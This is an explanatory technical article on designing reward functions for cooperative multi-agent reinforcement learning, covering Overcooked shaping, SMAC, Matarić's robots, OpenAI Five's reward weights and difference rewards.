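# Designing reward functions for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

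## What does a reward function do in a team of learning agents?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to do a job together. An agent is any program that observes its surroundings and picks actions, such as the controller of a warehouse robot, a car in a platoon or a video game character. A designer shapes the team's behaviour indirectly by writing a reward function, a rule that turns each moment's events into a number for each agent. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agents to increase the total they receive over time. The reward function must both define success and provide the feedback from which the agents learn, but a precise definition of success can be very poor feedback.

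### One agent

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. The environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. The agent's policy sets how likely it is to take each action in each state.

The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

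G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, 20 points received a hundred steps from now add about 7.3 to the current return. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Many algorithms do this by estimating Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s. In Q-learning, the classic example, each step moves the estimate for the action just taken towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Repeated updates pass information about a reward backwards, from the rewarded step to the step before it and so on towards the start, so they have nothing to pass back if the agent never receives a reward.

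### Several agents

The standard model for several agents is a stochastic game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for every combination of actions, and one reward function per agent. The agents' actions at one step form the joint action, and their policies form the joint policy. In a fully cooperative task, all agents share one reward function, so they all receive the same team reward.

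Agents rarely see the whole state. The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) extends the cooperative model with a rule for what each agent observes. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses it for combat tasks in which each agent's policy can depend only on its own past observations and actions. A unit sees nothing beyond a fixed radius, so it cannot tell whether a teammate outside that radius is alive or dead.

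A further difficulty arises because the teammates are learning too. Write P for the transition rule and π₂ for the policy of agent 2. What agent 1 experiences after its own action a₁ is an average over what agent 2 might do:

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over agent 2's actions a₂.

The transition function P stays fixed, but agent 2's policy π₂ changes with every update, so the environment's rules seem to change from agent 1's perspective. This is called non-stationarity. For example, a robot that puts parts on a shelf gets no reward while its partner ignores the shelf, but gets a good deal of reward once the partner has learned to look there. The robot's low estimate of the action's value, which was correct at first, is then wrong.

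If the other agents' policies stayed fixed, an agent could look for its best response, the policy that gives it the highest expected return against them. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent is playing a best response, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Suppose two robots must each go to a heavy box or a light one, and lifting either box takes both robots. The table gives the team reward.

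| | Robot 2: heavy | Robot 2: light |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1: heavy** | 10 | 0 |
| **Robot 1: light** | 0 | 2 |

Both matching choices are Nash equilibria, including the one worth only 2, because the team gets 0 if one robot switches away from the light box by itself. The best joint policy under a team reward is always an equilibrium, since any switch that raised one agent's return would raise everyone's, but an equilibrium is not always the best joint policy.

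The equilibrium a team reaches depends on what the partners do while they learn. If robot 2 goes to the heavy box with probability p, robot 1 can expect 10p from the heavy box and 2(1 − p) from the light one, so the heavy box is the best response when p is above one sixth. Two robots that start by choosing at random will probably find the good equilibrium.

Other games are less kind. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, include the "climbing game", which Claus and Boutilier proposed in 1998:

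| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **a2** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **a3** | 11 | −30 | 0 |

If its partner picks at random, agent 1 averages 3.7 with a1, −7.7 with a2 and −6.3 with a3. The same calculation for agent 2 favours b3, so both agents drift towards (a1, b3), where the reward is 5. Agent 2 can then raise the reward to 6 by moving to b2, after which agent 1 can raise it to 7 by moving to a2. They get stuck there because reaching the 11 would require both to change at once, and if either moves towards it alone, the team gets −30. The team reward defines success correctly, since the best outcome earns the most, but agents that improve step by step can easily settle for 7.

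### Task reward and shaping reward in Overcooked

The most common example in this literature is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two chefs move about a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, leave the soup to cook for 20 steps, transfer it to a dish and carry it to a serving counter, then repeat the process until the game ends, usually after 400 steps. Each chef has six actions: four moves, doing nothing, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the chef is facing. In Forced Coordination, one of the five original layouts, a counter divides the kitchen and neither chef can serve a soup alone, so one has to pass onions and dishes across to the other, who cooks.

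Each delivery earns 20 points. This is the task reward, which defines success and is how researchers judge the trained team. It is sparse because the team receives nothing until it completes the whole sequence. The environment's native shaping adds bonuses for intermediate events: 3 points for placing an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a dish when one is useful, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. The chef who performs the action gets the bonus. An ordinary soup takes three ingredient placements, one dish pickup and one soup pickup, so it earns 17 points of shaping reward in addition to the 20 points of task reward.

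During training, agent i learns from the task reward plus its own shaping reward. After training, only the task reward counts towards the score. Studies combine the two rewards differently. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026), a study of rewards written by language models, adds the whole task reward to each agent's shaping reward. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) first divides the task reward by the number of agents, so a delivery is worth 10 to each chef and a 3-point bonus is twice as large relative to the delivery reward. Carroll and colleagues shrank the bonuses to zero during training, whereas Urgun kept them constant. Two papers that both report "the Overcooked reward" may therefore have trained on different rewards.

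Designers add shaping because a team can fail to learn from the task reward alone. Urgun and Gungor trained teams on only the task reward in two layouts, with five runs in each, and every run ended with a return of 0.0. Early in training, the chefs act more or less at random. To earn anything, they must happen to fetch and place three onions, start cooking, wait, get a dish, pick up the soup and deliver it, in that order. In Forced Coordination, one chef must also pass each onion to the other across a counter, so putting an onion there helps only if the other chef happens to pick it up. Until the first delivery, a useful action earns the same zero reward as walking into a wall. The runs were fairly short, at 409,600 steps or about a thousand episodes each, so the results show how hard it is to learn from the task reward alone with that much training, but not that it could never work.

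Shaping is risky because the extra points can change which behaviour scores highest. Potential-based shaping, a restricted form, has been proven to leave the task's solutions unchanged under certain conditions, but event bonuses like those in Overcooked have no such guarantee.

### Credit over time and credit between agents

If a delivery earns a reward at step 150, each chef has taken 150 actions by then, of which perhaps a few dozen helped. Working out which ones helped is called credit assignment over time. A single agent faces this problem too, and the usual solution is to use value estimates that pass information backwards step by step. A bonus when an onion goes into the pot also helps, because it shortens the wait between an action and its reward.

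A team has to solve a second problem, credit assignment between agents. Both chefs receive the same 20 points even if one did all the work and the other walked in circles. The learning algorithm then reinforces the walking along with the cooking. Discounting doesn't help, because the two chefs acted at the same time. Difference rewards are one attempt to fix this through the reward itself. They reward each agent for what the team would have lost without it.

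Credit allocation is the designer's decision about who receives a given shaping reward, whereas credit assignment is a problem for the learner. When the cook in Forced Coordination drops an onion into the pot, native shaping gives the cook 3 points and the chef who handed over the onion nothing. The designer could instead have given 1.5 points to each, or all 3 to the chef who handed over the onion.

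### Kinds of learner

Whether that decision has any effect depends on the learning algorithm. Three families recur in the experiments.

**Independent Q-learning** runs an ordinary Q-learner for each agent. Each agent estimates the value of its own actions from its own history and treats its teammates as part of the environment. The method is simple, but each agent's environment is non-stationary because its teammates' policies change as they learn.

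**MAPPO** (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the expected return. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the algorithm makes that action more likely. The difference between the outcome and the estimate is called the advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one update can change the policy. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) explains that MAPPO needs the critic only during training, so the critic can use information that the individual agents will not have when they act. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution. In the independent variant, IPPO, the critic, like the actor, has only local information.

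**Value factorisation** learns one value for the joint action, built from a separate value for each agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add these values, so Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ. QMIX replaces the sum with a small "mixing" network whose weights cannot be negative. As Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) describe in *JaxMARL*, this constraint ensures that the team's best joint action is still the one in which each agent picks its own best action. The training error comes from comparing Q_tot with the team reward, and the network learns how much each agent's value should contribute to the total.

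One design for the onion bonus might give the cook 3, while another gives each chef 1.5. A learner that optimises a single team reward first adds the agents' shaping rewards together, so it gets 3 in both cases, makes the same update and trains the same team. QMIX and VDN work this way, as does MAPPO in its original form, which assumes that all agents share one reward.

Urgun and Gungor changed MAPPO to remove this blindness. Their critic has one output per agent, and each agent's advantage builds on that agent's own reward through the error term

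δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now),

where Vᵢ is the critic's estimate of agent i's return. Moving points from one chef to the other now changes both chefs' updates even though the team total stays the same. Independent Q-learning has this property as well, provided that the environment hands each agent its own reward and not the team's. The name of the algorithm does not settle the matter, then. Any finding about who should get the credit applies only to learners that keep the agents' rewards apart.

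### Level-Based Foraging

In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk around a grid and collect food. Every agent and every food item has a level, and a group can load an item if its members stand next to it, choose the load action together, and have levels that add up to at least the item's level. Papoudakis and colleagues give the reward of agent i for a successful load as

rᵢ = (food level × level of agent i) / (sum of all food levels × sum of the loading agents' levels).

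In the version that Urgun and Gungor use, two level-1 agents collect three level-2 items. Each time they load an item, each agent receives a reward of (2 × 1) / (6 × 2), or one sixth, so a team that collects everything receives 1 in total. The environment has no built-in reward shaping. Only the agents that help load an item are rewarded, so agents have a reason to compete for any item that one of them can load alone. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore describes the environment as a mixture of cooperation and competition. Researchers make it fully cooperative by setting every item's level to the sum of all the agents' levels, so that everyone must load at once, or by giving all agents the same reward.

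In the all-together version, a sparse reward quickly gets harder to find as the team grows. Each agent has six actions, so two agents that already stand beside the food and choose at random will both load on one step in 36, on average. For three agents it is one step in 216, and they have to reach the food first. Papoudakis and colleagues tested nine algorithms, and none learned this version with three or more agents. Larger grids were still a problem several years later. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) reports that every method except its own stayed at zero reward on 11-by-11 cooperative tasks. Agents can still learn from a sparse reward when they can find it by chance. With two agents on a 10-by-10 grid, Urgun and Gungor's learner reached an average of 0.704 out of 1 from the task reward alone, though results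 varied widely between runs.

### SMAC and SMAX

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the game's built-in scripted AI controls the enemy units. An agent's unit can see to a distance of nine and shoot to a distance of six. The aim is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward gives points for damage to enemies and for each enemy killed, as well as for victory. Samvelyan and colleagues also offer a sparse reward that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, though they recommend the default for fair comparisons.

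*Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that SMAC gives 10 points for a kill and 200 for a win. *SMAClite* (2023) explains that the environment then rescales the rewards so that the return lies between 0 and 20. Because the win bonus is fixed while the points for damage and kills grow with the size of the enemy army, winning makes up a smaller share of the return in larger battles. Against 30 marines, the kills are worth 300 points, more than the win. Rutherford and colleagues report that a team acting at random in this battle collects about 10 of the possible 20. A team can therefore earn a respectable return on a large SMAC map while hardly ever winning, so the win rate is a better measure of performance.

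SMAX, by Rutherford and colleagues, is a faster imitation of SMAC that does not need the StarCraft II engine. Its default reward gives half of the total return for reducing enemy health and half for winning, whatever the size of the armies. Urgun separates the two parts. The task reward is 1 if the team eliminates all enemies and has at least one unit left alive, so its average over many battles is the win rate. The points for reducing enemy health are the native shaping.

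## Why does reward design depend so much on the designer's judgement?

A task description specifies which outcomes are good. To write a shaping reward, a designer also has to know how a team reaches a good outcome and what would help it learn to do so. The description rarely covers either. "Serve as many soups as possible" fully states the Overcooked task, but it leaves at least four choices to the designer.

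| Choice | Overcooked's native shaping | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Which events earn a bonus | Placing an ingredient, picking up a useful dish, picking up a soup | Passing an onion across the counter |
| How much each event earns | 3, 3 and 5 points | 1, 1 and 10 points |
| Which agents receive it | The chef who acts | Both chefs |
| How long it lasts | Fades to zero in some studies, stays constant in others | Stops after the first delivery |

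Every option in the table fits the task description, because only deliveries count in the end. The options differ in how fast a team learns and which habits it picks up. Both depend on the kitchen, the learning algorithm and the length of training, none of which appear in the description.

Choosing which events to reward requires knowing how the task is done. A bonus for passing onions makes sense in Forced Coordination, where every onion has to cross the counter. In an open kitchen, where a chef can walk to the pot, the same bonus may reward a detour.

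The weights are even harder to choose, because their effect depends on settings outside the reward function. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 3 points now is worth as much as a 20-point delivery 189 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth as much as a delivery only 18 steps away, which is less time than a soup takes to cook. A designer who fades out the bonus must also guess when the team will be able to manage without it.

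### Teammates change what an action is worth

With one agent, a designer can at least ask whether an action is useful in a given state. In a team, the answer also depends on what the others are doing. Take the two robots from the first section, which earn 10 for the heavy box, 2 for the light one and 0 if they split up. Suppose the designer pays robot 1 a bonus b for going to the heavy box. If robot 2 goes there with probability p, robot 1 prefers the heavy box when

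10p + b > 2(1 − p), or b > 2 − 12p.

If robot 2 hardly ever goes to the heavy box, the bonus has to be close to 2. At p = 0.1 it only has to exceed 0.8, and once p is above one sixth, robot 1 needs no bonus at all. The right bonus therefore changes as robot 2 learns. A high bonus is not always safe, because if robot 2 has settled on the light box, any bonus above 2 keeps robot 1 waiting alone at the heavy one, and the team earns nothing. So the designer has to predict how the partners will behave during training, as well as decide how the finished team should work.

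### Matarić's foraging robots

Early work on robot teams put a good deal of knowledge into the reward. Matarić (1994), in *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, trained groups of up to four wheeled robots to collect pucks and carry them to a home area. The workspace was small, so the robots often got in each other's way. Matarić remarked that researchers rarely discussed the design of reward functions, although it was perhaps the hardest part of setting up a learning algorithm.

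Much of the designer's knowledge went into the robots before the first reward. Each robot learned separately which of four ready-made behaviours to switch on: wandering, spreading out, going home or resting. It chose based on whether it had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near and whether it was "night" by its internal clock. These four yes-or-no facts give 16 conditions, and so 64 pairs of condition and behaviour. The robots did not learn to drive or grip, and picking up a puck, dropping it at home and avoiding obstacles were fixed reflexes.

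The simplest reward function gave a robot points only for dropping a puck at home. Matarić's alternative "heterogeneous reward function" summed rewards and penalties for several events. A robot gained points for grasping a puck, for dropping one at home and for being at home when night ended. It lost points for dropping a puck elsewhere or for waking up away from home. These rewards and penalties encoded the steps of a foraging trip and the rule that robots should spend the night at home.

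Events can be far apart, so she also added two "progress estimators", which gave rewards while a behaviour was still running. When a robot held a puck, one estimator rewarded movement towards home and penalised movement away. When another robot was close, the other estimator rewarded a growing distance between the two robots and penalised anything else. If a behaviour made no progress for a set time, the robot dropped it and tried another.

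The estimators also kept the robots from learning the wrong lesson from lucky accidents. A robot carrying a puck might swerve around an obstacle and happen to end up at home. If it were rewarded only for delivery, it would credit the swerve. A steady reward for getting closer to home outweighs the occasional fluke. It encodes what a person finds obvious, that getting home means reducing the distance to it.

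Matarić ran 20 trials of 15 minutes with each of three schemes and measured how much of the correct policy the robots had learned.

| Reward | Learning rule | Share of the correct policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery only | Q-learning | At most one third |
| Several events | Running total of reward for each pair | At least one half |
| Several events and progress estimators | Running total of reward for each pair | At least two thirds |

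Both the learning rule and the reward changed between the first two rows, so either could explain the gap. The last two rows differ only in the progress estimators, so they are better evidence that the shaping helped. Matarić had worked out the "correct policy" by hand from earlier experiments, so the score measures agreement with the designer rather than pucks collected. But she had first tested that policy against alternatives, so agreement with it probably did improve foraging.

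She also found that changing the relative weights of the event rewards and the two estimators made learning neither faster nor more stable, which she put down to the independence of the subgoals. The choice of what to reward made more difference. The robots were slow to learn to search for pucks, the part of the job for which she had no progress measure. But shaping does not always beat a simpler reward. Balch found in *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* that shaped and local rewards performed about equally well in another foraging team.

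Learning also took longer as Matarić added robots, especially where no estimator applied. She considered teaching the robots to yield to each other in crowded spots, but a robot gains no direct benefit from yielding, so rewarding individual progress does little to teach it. *Using Communication to Reduce Locality in Multi-Robot Learning* (Matarić, 1997) describes a later experiment in which four robots learned social rules by sharing rewards over the radio. Matarić had changed which robots received rewards because the original allocation could not teach the behaviour she wanted.

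Matarić (1996) argued in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* that reinforcement learning still requires knowledge of the task but hides it in the reward function, often in an improvised form.

### OpenAI Five's reward weights

A quarter of a century later, a much larger project still relied on this kind of knowledge. OpenAI Five was a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five "heroes" fight their way along three paths, or lanes, and win by destroying the main building in the enemy base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions for each agent. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list 21 rewarded outcomes with a weight for each, including these:

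| Outcome | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Own hero dies | −1 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who did it |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | The hero who gained it |
| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 | The hero who gained it |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | That hero |

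Killing an enemy brings gold and experience, which earn so much reward that the designers subtracted some of it with a penalty for the kill. On its own, that penalty looks like a mistake. Nobody can judge one of these weights without knowing the others and which events happen together in the game.

The barracks entry is also misleading on its own. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so rewards from late events would far outweigh those from early ones. The designers therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. A barracks that falls after half an hour earns about 1.3, well below the 5 for a win. They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own, and used a setting called "team spirit" to control how much teammates shared their rewards.

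The team wrote this reward function once, at the start of the project, based on its members' familiarity with the game. They made small adjustments when the game's publisher released new versions, and they report that their first choice of what to reward "worked fairly well". The history of those adjustments is mostly lost because Berner and colleagues' log of major changes leaves out changes to the reward weights, which they counted as minor. They also did not test the weights one by one, because each experiment cost too much. The formula that turned a hero's health into reward did not change during the project.

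The designers added the lane penalty later, after the five agents began moving as a pack in a single lane, which won fights but gave up the resources in the other two. They assigned each hero to certain lanes at random and penalised it for leaving them. When they later compared training with and without the lane assignments, they found little benefit and concluded that the fix may not have been necessary. Even people who knew the game well and could watch the agents play may have misjudged what the reward needed.

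Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment without shaping, in which the reward depended only on winning or losing. The agents learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, reaching a skill rating of 155 against the program's rating of about 100, but they needed far more training than agents with the shaped reward. The version that beat the champions was rated 254. Training against copies of themselves gave the agents an advantage over the chefs in Overcooked, because one side wins every finished game and even beginners get some feedback. The designers also had to lengthen the agents' planning horizon from three minutes to an hour, so removing the shaping weights made another setting matter more.

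An accidental discovery showed that the shaped reward did not fully match the real goal of winning. While investigating a bug, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Training had not produced this improvement, and Berner and colleagues believe this is because the shaped reward stayed about the same while the win rate rose.

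### How practitioners choose rewards

OpenAI's way of working was common. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. The researchers then watched 30 people from four US research universities, most of them doctoral students, do the same. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud.

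The task had a single agent on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward function had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. All the available algorithms could learn from the task reward alone, yet 97% of participants added shaping. On average, they tried 4.1 different reward functions.

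Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the real task. Although the task was very simple, only 47% of the experts' rewards led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in opposite corners, compared with 83% when they were in neighbouring corners.

The usual cause was a seemingly sensible approach, taken by 83% of participants, of ranking the four situations from worst to best and assigning numbers to match. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty only, 0.3 for hungry only and 1 for neither. Because a learner maximises the total reward over time, the best policy under this reward was to stay by the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 a step and never eating. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards add up.

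The second problem was overfitting, which here means tuning a reward so closely to one learning algorithm or its settings that it works badly with others. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward tried by the 22 participants who had tested several and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. They used standard versions of three algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one of the algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 over training with one algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm. The test left out each participant's own choice of algorithm, so it shows that the submitted rewards transferred poorly to other algorithms, but not that they were the best choice for the set-up in which people had tuned them.

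A larger computer experiment supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for this task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. Among 107 rewards that participants had written, the highest correlation between any two algorithms' rankings was 0.25. If the same is true for teams of agents, a benchmark with fixed native shaping may favour whichever algorithm its designers were using when they chose the bonuses.

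That remains a guess, because the study covered one task with one agent. Newer studies of reward designers have the same limit. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) had 11 practitioners choose between ready-made rewards for the same food-and-water task, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) had 11 practitioners set the weights themselves in a more complex environment. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) comes closer to a team setting, with four agents in an orchard. However, its 21 participants only judged whether one of the agents behaved respectfully, and most of them were unfamiliar with reinforcement learning. No published study seems to have observed people designing rewards for a team, where they would also have to decide which agents to reward and predict how each agent's partners will learn.

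## Should agents be rewarded for the team's result, their own result or their contribution?

Designers must choose whether to reward each agent for the whole team's performance (a team reward), its own actions (a local reward) or its contribution to the team (a difference reward). Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, frame this problem by asking which reward functions will produce a good result for the whole system if every agent succeeds in earning its own reward.

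### One team under three rewards

Suppose agents A, B and C can observe sites worth 10, 4 and 3 points, and a second observer at a site adds nothing. A and B are both at the 10-point site and C is at the 4-point site, so the team's performance G is 14. If z is the joint action, the difference reward of agent i is

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i).

Without A, B would still observe the 10-point site and the team would still score 14, so A's difference reward is 0. The table shows what changes if A moves to the empty site.

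| Where A is | Team reward | A's local reward | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-point site, with B | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| 3-point site, alone | 17 | 3 | 3 |

The move raises both the team reward and the difference reward by 3 but lowers the local reward by 7. Under the local reward, every agent prefers the 10-point site whatever the others do, so all three end up there and the team scores 10. Splitting each site's value among its observers helps only partly. A and B then get 5 points each at the 10-point site, and neither gains by leaving for the 3-point site or for half of C's 4 points. C would not give up 4 points for a third of 10, so the team stays at 14.

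A local reward can also leave agents with no reason to help each other. When Urgun and Gungor gave bonuses only to the chef who acted, the chef who supplied ingredients in Forced Coordination stopped doing so.

*Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (Mao, Gong and Xiao, 2020) calls agents trained on local rewards "selfish" and warns that a team reward can produce "lazy" ones. In our example, the team reward gives A 14 points for duplicating B's work. A would get 17 by moving, so the reward favours moving, but A has to learn this from a reward that also depends on what B and C do. Some designers penalise idleness directly. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025), a reward learned from a language model's judgements turned negative when an agent did nothing useful while its teammate made progress.

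### Factoredness and learnability

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, look for two properties in an agent's reward. A reward is factored if, whenever one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, that agent's reward rises exactly when the team's performance rises. A reward has high learnability if it responds strongly to the agent's own action and weakly to everyone else's. Roughly,

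learnability = change in reward when the agent switches action ÷ typical variation in reward due to the other agents.

The team reward is factored by definition, but its learnability is poor. Suppose C is still learning and reaches the 4-point site only half the time. A's team reward is then 14 or 10 at the 10-point site and 17 or 13 at the 3-point site. If A tries the 10-point site when C reaches its site and the 3-point site when C doesn't, A receives 14 and then 13, and wrongly concludes that the 10-point site is better. A's difference reward is 0 at the 10-point site and 3 at the 3-point site whether or not C reaches its site, because C's points appear in both terms of the difference and cancel.

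The problem gets worse as the team grows. C's arriving and leaving gives the team reward a standard deviation of 2 points. If ten teammates behaved like C, each at its own site, the standard deviation would be 6.3, while A's move would still be worth only 3 points. Teammates also add noise to difference rewards. If B leaves the 10-point site, A's difference reward there jumps from 0 to 10. But A's difference reward is affected only by teammates whose work overlaps with A's.

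*Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) argues that poor credit assignment produces noisy advantage estimates in policy-gradient methods such as MAPPO. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the noise to the other agents' contributions. Agents can average out this noise, but doing so takes more experience.

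Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer measured the difference in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Each week, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with y visitors earned α·y·e^(−y/6) points, which is highest with six visitors. In one version only one night could earn points (α = 7 for that night), and in the other all seven nights counted equally (α = 1 for each). The results are averages over 50 runs.

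| Reward | One night counts | All nights count |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | Best possible performance | Best possible performance |
| Team reward | Same result after 1,250 weeks, over 4 times as long | Same result after 6,500 weeks, over 30 times as long |
| Equal share of the night's value | Poor, and worse with learning | Poor, and worse with learning |

The equal share failed because agents kept joining a night that was already too crowded. When only one night counts, six visitors produce 15.5 points, 12 produce 11.4 and 24 produce 3.1. An agent that goes on another night gets nothing, so even a tiny share of the crowded night's points is better. The difference reward lowers each visitor's reward by the number of points its presence takes from the others. It was also easy to compute here, since an agent only needed to know how many others had come on the same night.

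### What to subtract

Removing the agent is only one way to build a difference reward. In a one-step game, the designer can subtract any term that the agent's own action cannot change. Call that term K, and suppose agent i is choosing between actions a and a′ while the others' actions z₋ᵢ stay fixed:

[G(a, z₋ᵢ) − K(z₋ᵢ)] − [G(a′, z₋ᵢ) − K(z₋ᵢ)] = G(a, z₋ᵢ) − G(a′, z₋ᵢ).

K cancels when the agent compares its actions, so it ranks them exactly as it would under the team reward. Its best responses and the team's Nash equilibria therefore stay the same.

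The "wonderful life" utility is named after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would be if he had never been born. It takes the team's actual performance and subtracts what the team would have achieved with the agent's action fixed at some chosen value, which may stand for absence. The "aristocrat" utility instead subtracts the team's average performance over all the agent's possible actions, weighted by their probabilities. If B and C stay where they are and A is equally likely to choose any site, the team scores 14, 14 or 17, so the utility subtracts the average, 15.

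| A's choice | G | Wonderful life, A absent (G − 14) | Wonderful life, A fixed at the 3-point site (G − 17) | Aristocrat (G − 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-point site | 14 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| 4-point site | 14 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| 3-point site | 17 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In every column, the 3-point site comes out 3 points ahead. The columns differ in how much they remove the noise caused by teammates B and C moving about. Tumer and Wolpert show that, under mild approximations, the aristocrat utility has the highest learnability of any difference reward, though the average it uses can be hard to compute.

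One experiment compared these rewards on a collection of faulty measuring devices. Each device had an agent that decided whether to include it, and the aim was to pick a set whose errors nearly cancelled out. With 100 agents and 200 time steps, agents with the team reward struggled to learn. A simple search that kept any better selection it found did better, and agents with the aristocrat utility did best. With 1,000 agents, the aristocrat utility beat the search by a factor of about 20. Results with the wonderful life utility improved with size at only about the same rate as random selection, so two factored rewards can perform very differently.

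Difference rewards help little when every agent is indispensable. In Forced Coordination, removing either chef for the whole game reduces the team reward to 0, so each chef's difference reward equals the full team reward. Difference rewards also don't remove bad equilibria. When two robots lift the light box from the first section, each gets a difference reward of 2, and either would get 0 by going to the heavy box alone.

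### Why subtraction can fail over many steps

The argument for subtraction holds only if the agent can't change the subtracted term. Over several steps, the agent often can change it, because its actions affect the later states on which that term depends.

Suppose agent A can open a gate at step 1, which earns nothing by itself, and agent B collects 10 points at step 2 if the gate is open. The team reward gives A a good reason to open it. A difference reward computed separately at each step does not, if it removes only what A does at that step. At step 1 the team earns nothing with or without A's action, so the difference is 0. At step 2 the gate is already open and B collects the 10 points whatever A does at that step, so the difference is 10 − 10 = 0. A therefore gets 0 in total whether or not it opens the gate.

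The proper comparison would be to replay the whole episode without A. The gate would stay shut, B would collect nothing, and A's contribution would be 10. But replaying the episode requires a simulator and an assumption about how B would have behaved without A.

Wolpert and colleagues found a similar failure when agents influence each other directly. In a variant of the bar problem, each "leader" has two "followers" that always go on the same night as the leader. When the leader is removed to calculate the subtracted term, its followers stay on the night it chose, so the term depends on the leader's choice. The leader can get a higher reward by choosing a night on which its followers would do badly without it, even if all three do badly together. With payoffs designed to create this problem, team performance started low and fell as the agents learned. When the researchers then grouped agents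 whose choices tended to match and removed each group as a unit, performance jumped to the best possible level.

The same difficulty affects a more recent method. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) combine the aristocrat utility with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm. At every step, they subtract the average reward over the agent's possible actions from the team reward. They argue that this reduces noise without changing the average update, so the agents still improve the team reward.

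Castellini and colleagues' proof has a gap when episodes last more than one step. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) states the standard rule that subtracting a baseline introduces no bias as long as the baseline depends only on the current state. Castellini and colleagues' baseline also contains terms for later states, which the agent's current action helps to bring about, but their proof treats those terms as constants. If the rewards are exact, each later difference reward averages to zero whatever state the agent has reached, because the subtracted amount is the average of what the agent can expect there. This leaves only the immediate effect of an action, so A would never learn to open the gate.

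*Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2022) treats this as a trade-off between credit assignment and bias. Its method subtracts less from later rewards. In the formula on Li and Xie's (2022) slides, a setting β between 0 and 1 controls the subtraction. With β = 0.5, the method subtracts half of the average from the current reward, a quarter from the next and an eighth from the one after. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary team reward, and setting it to 1 subtracts the full average at every step. The slides report good results in SMAC with values in between.

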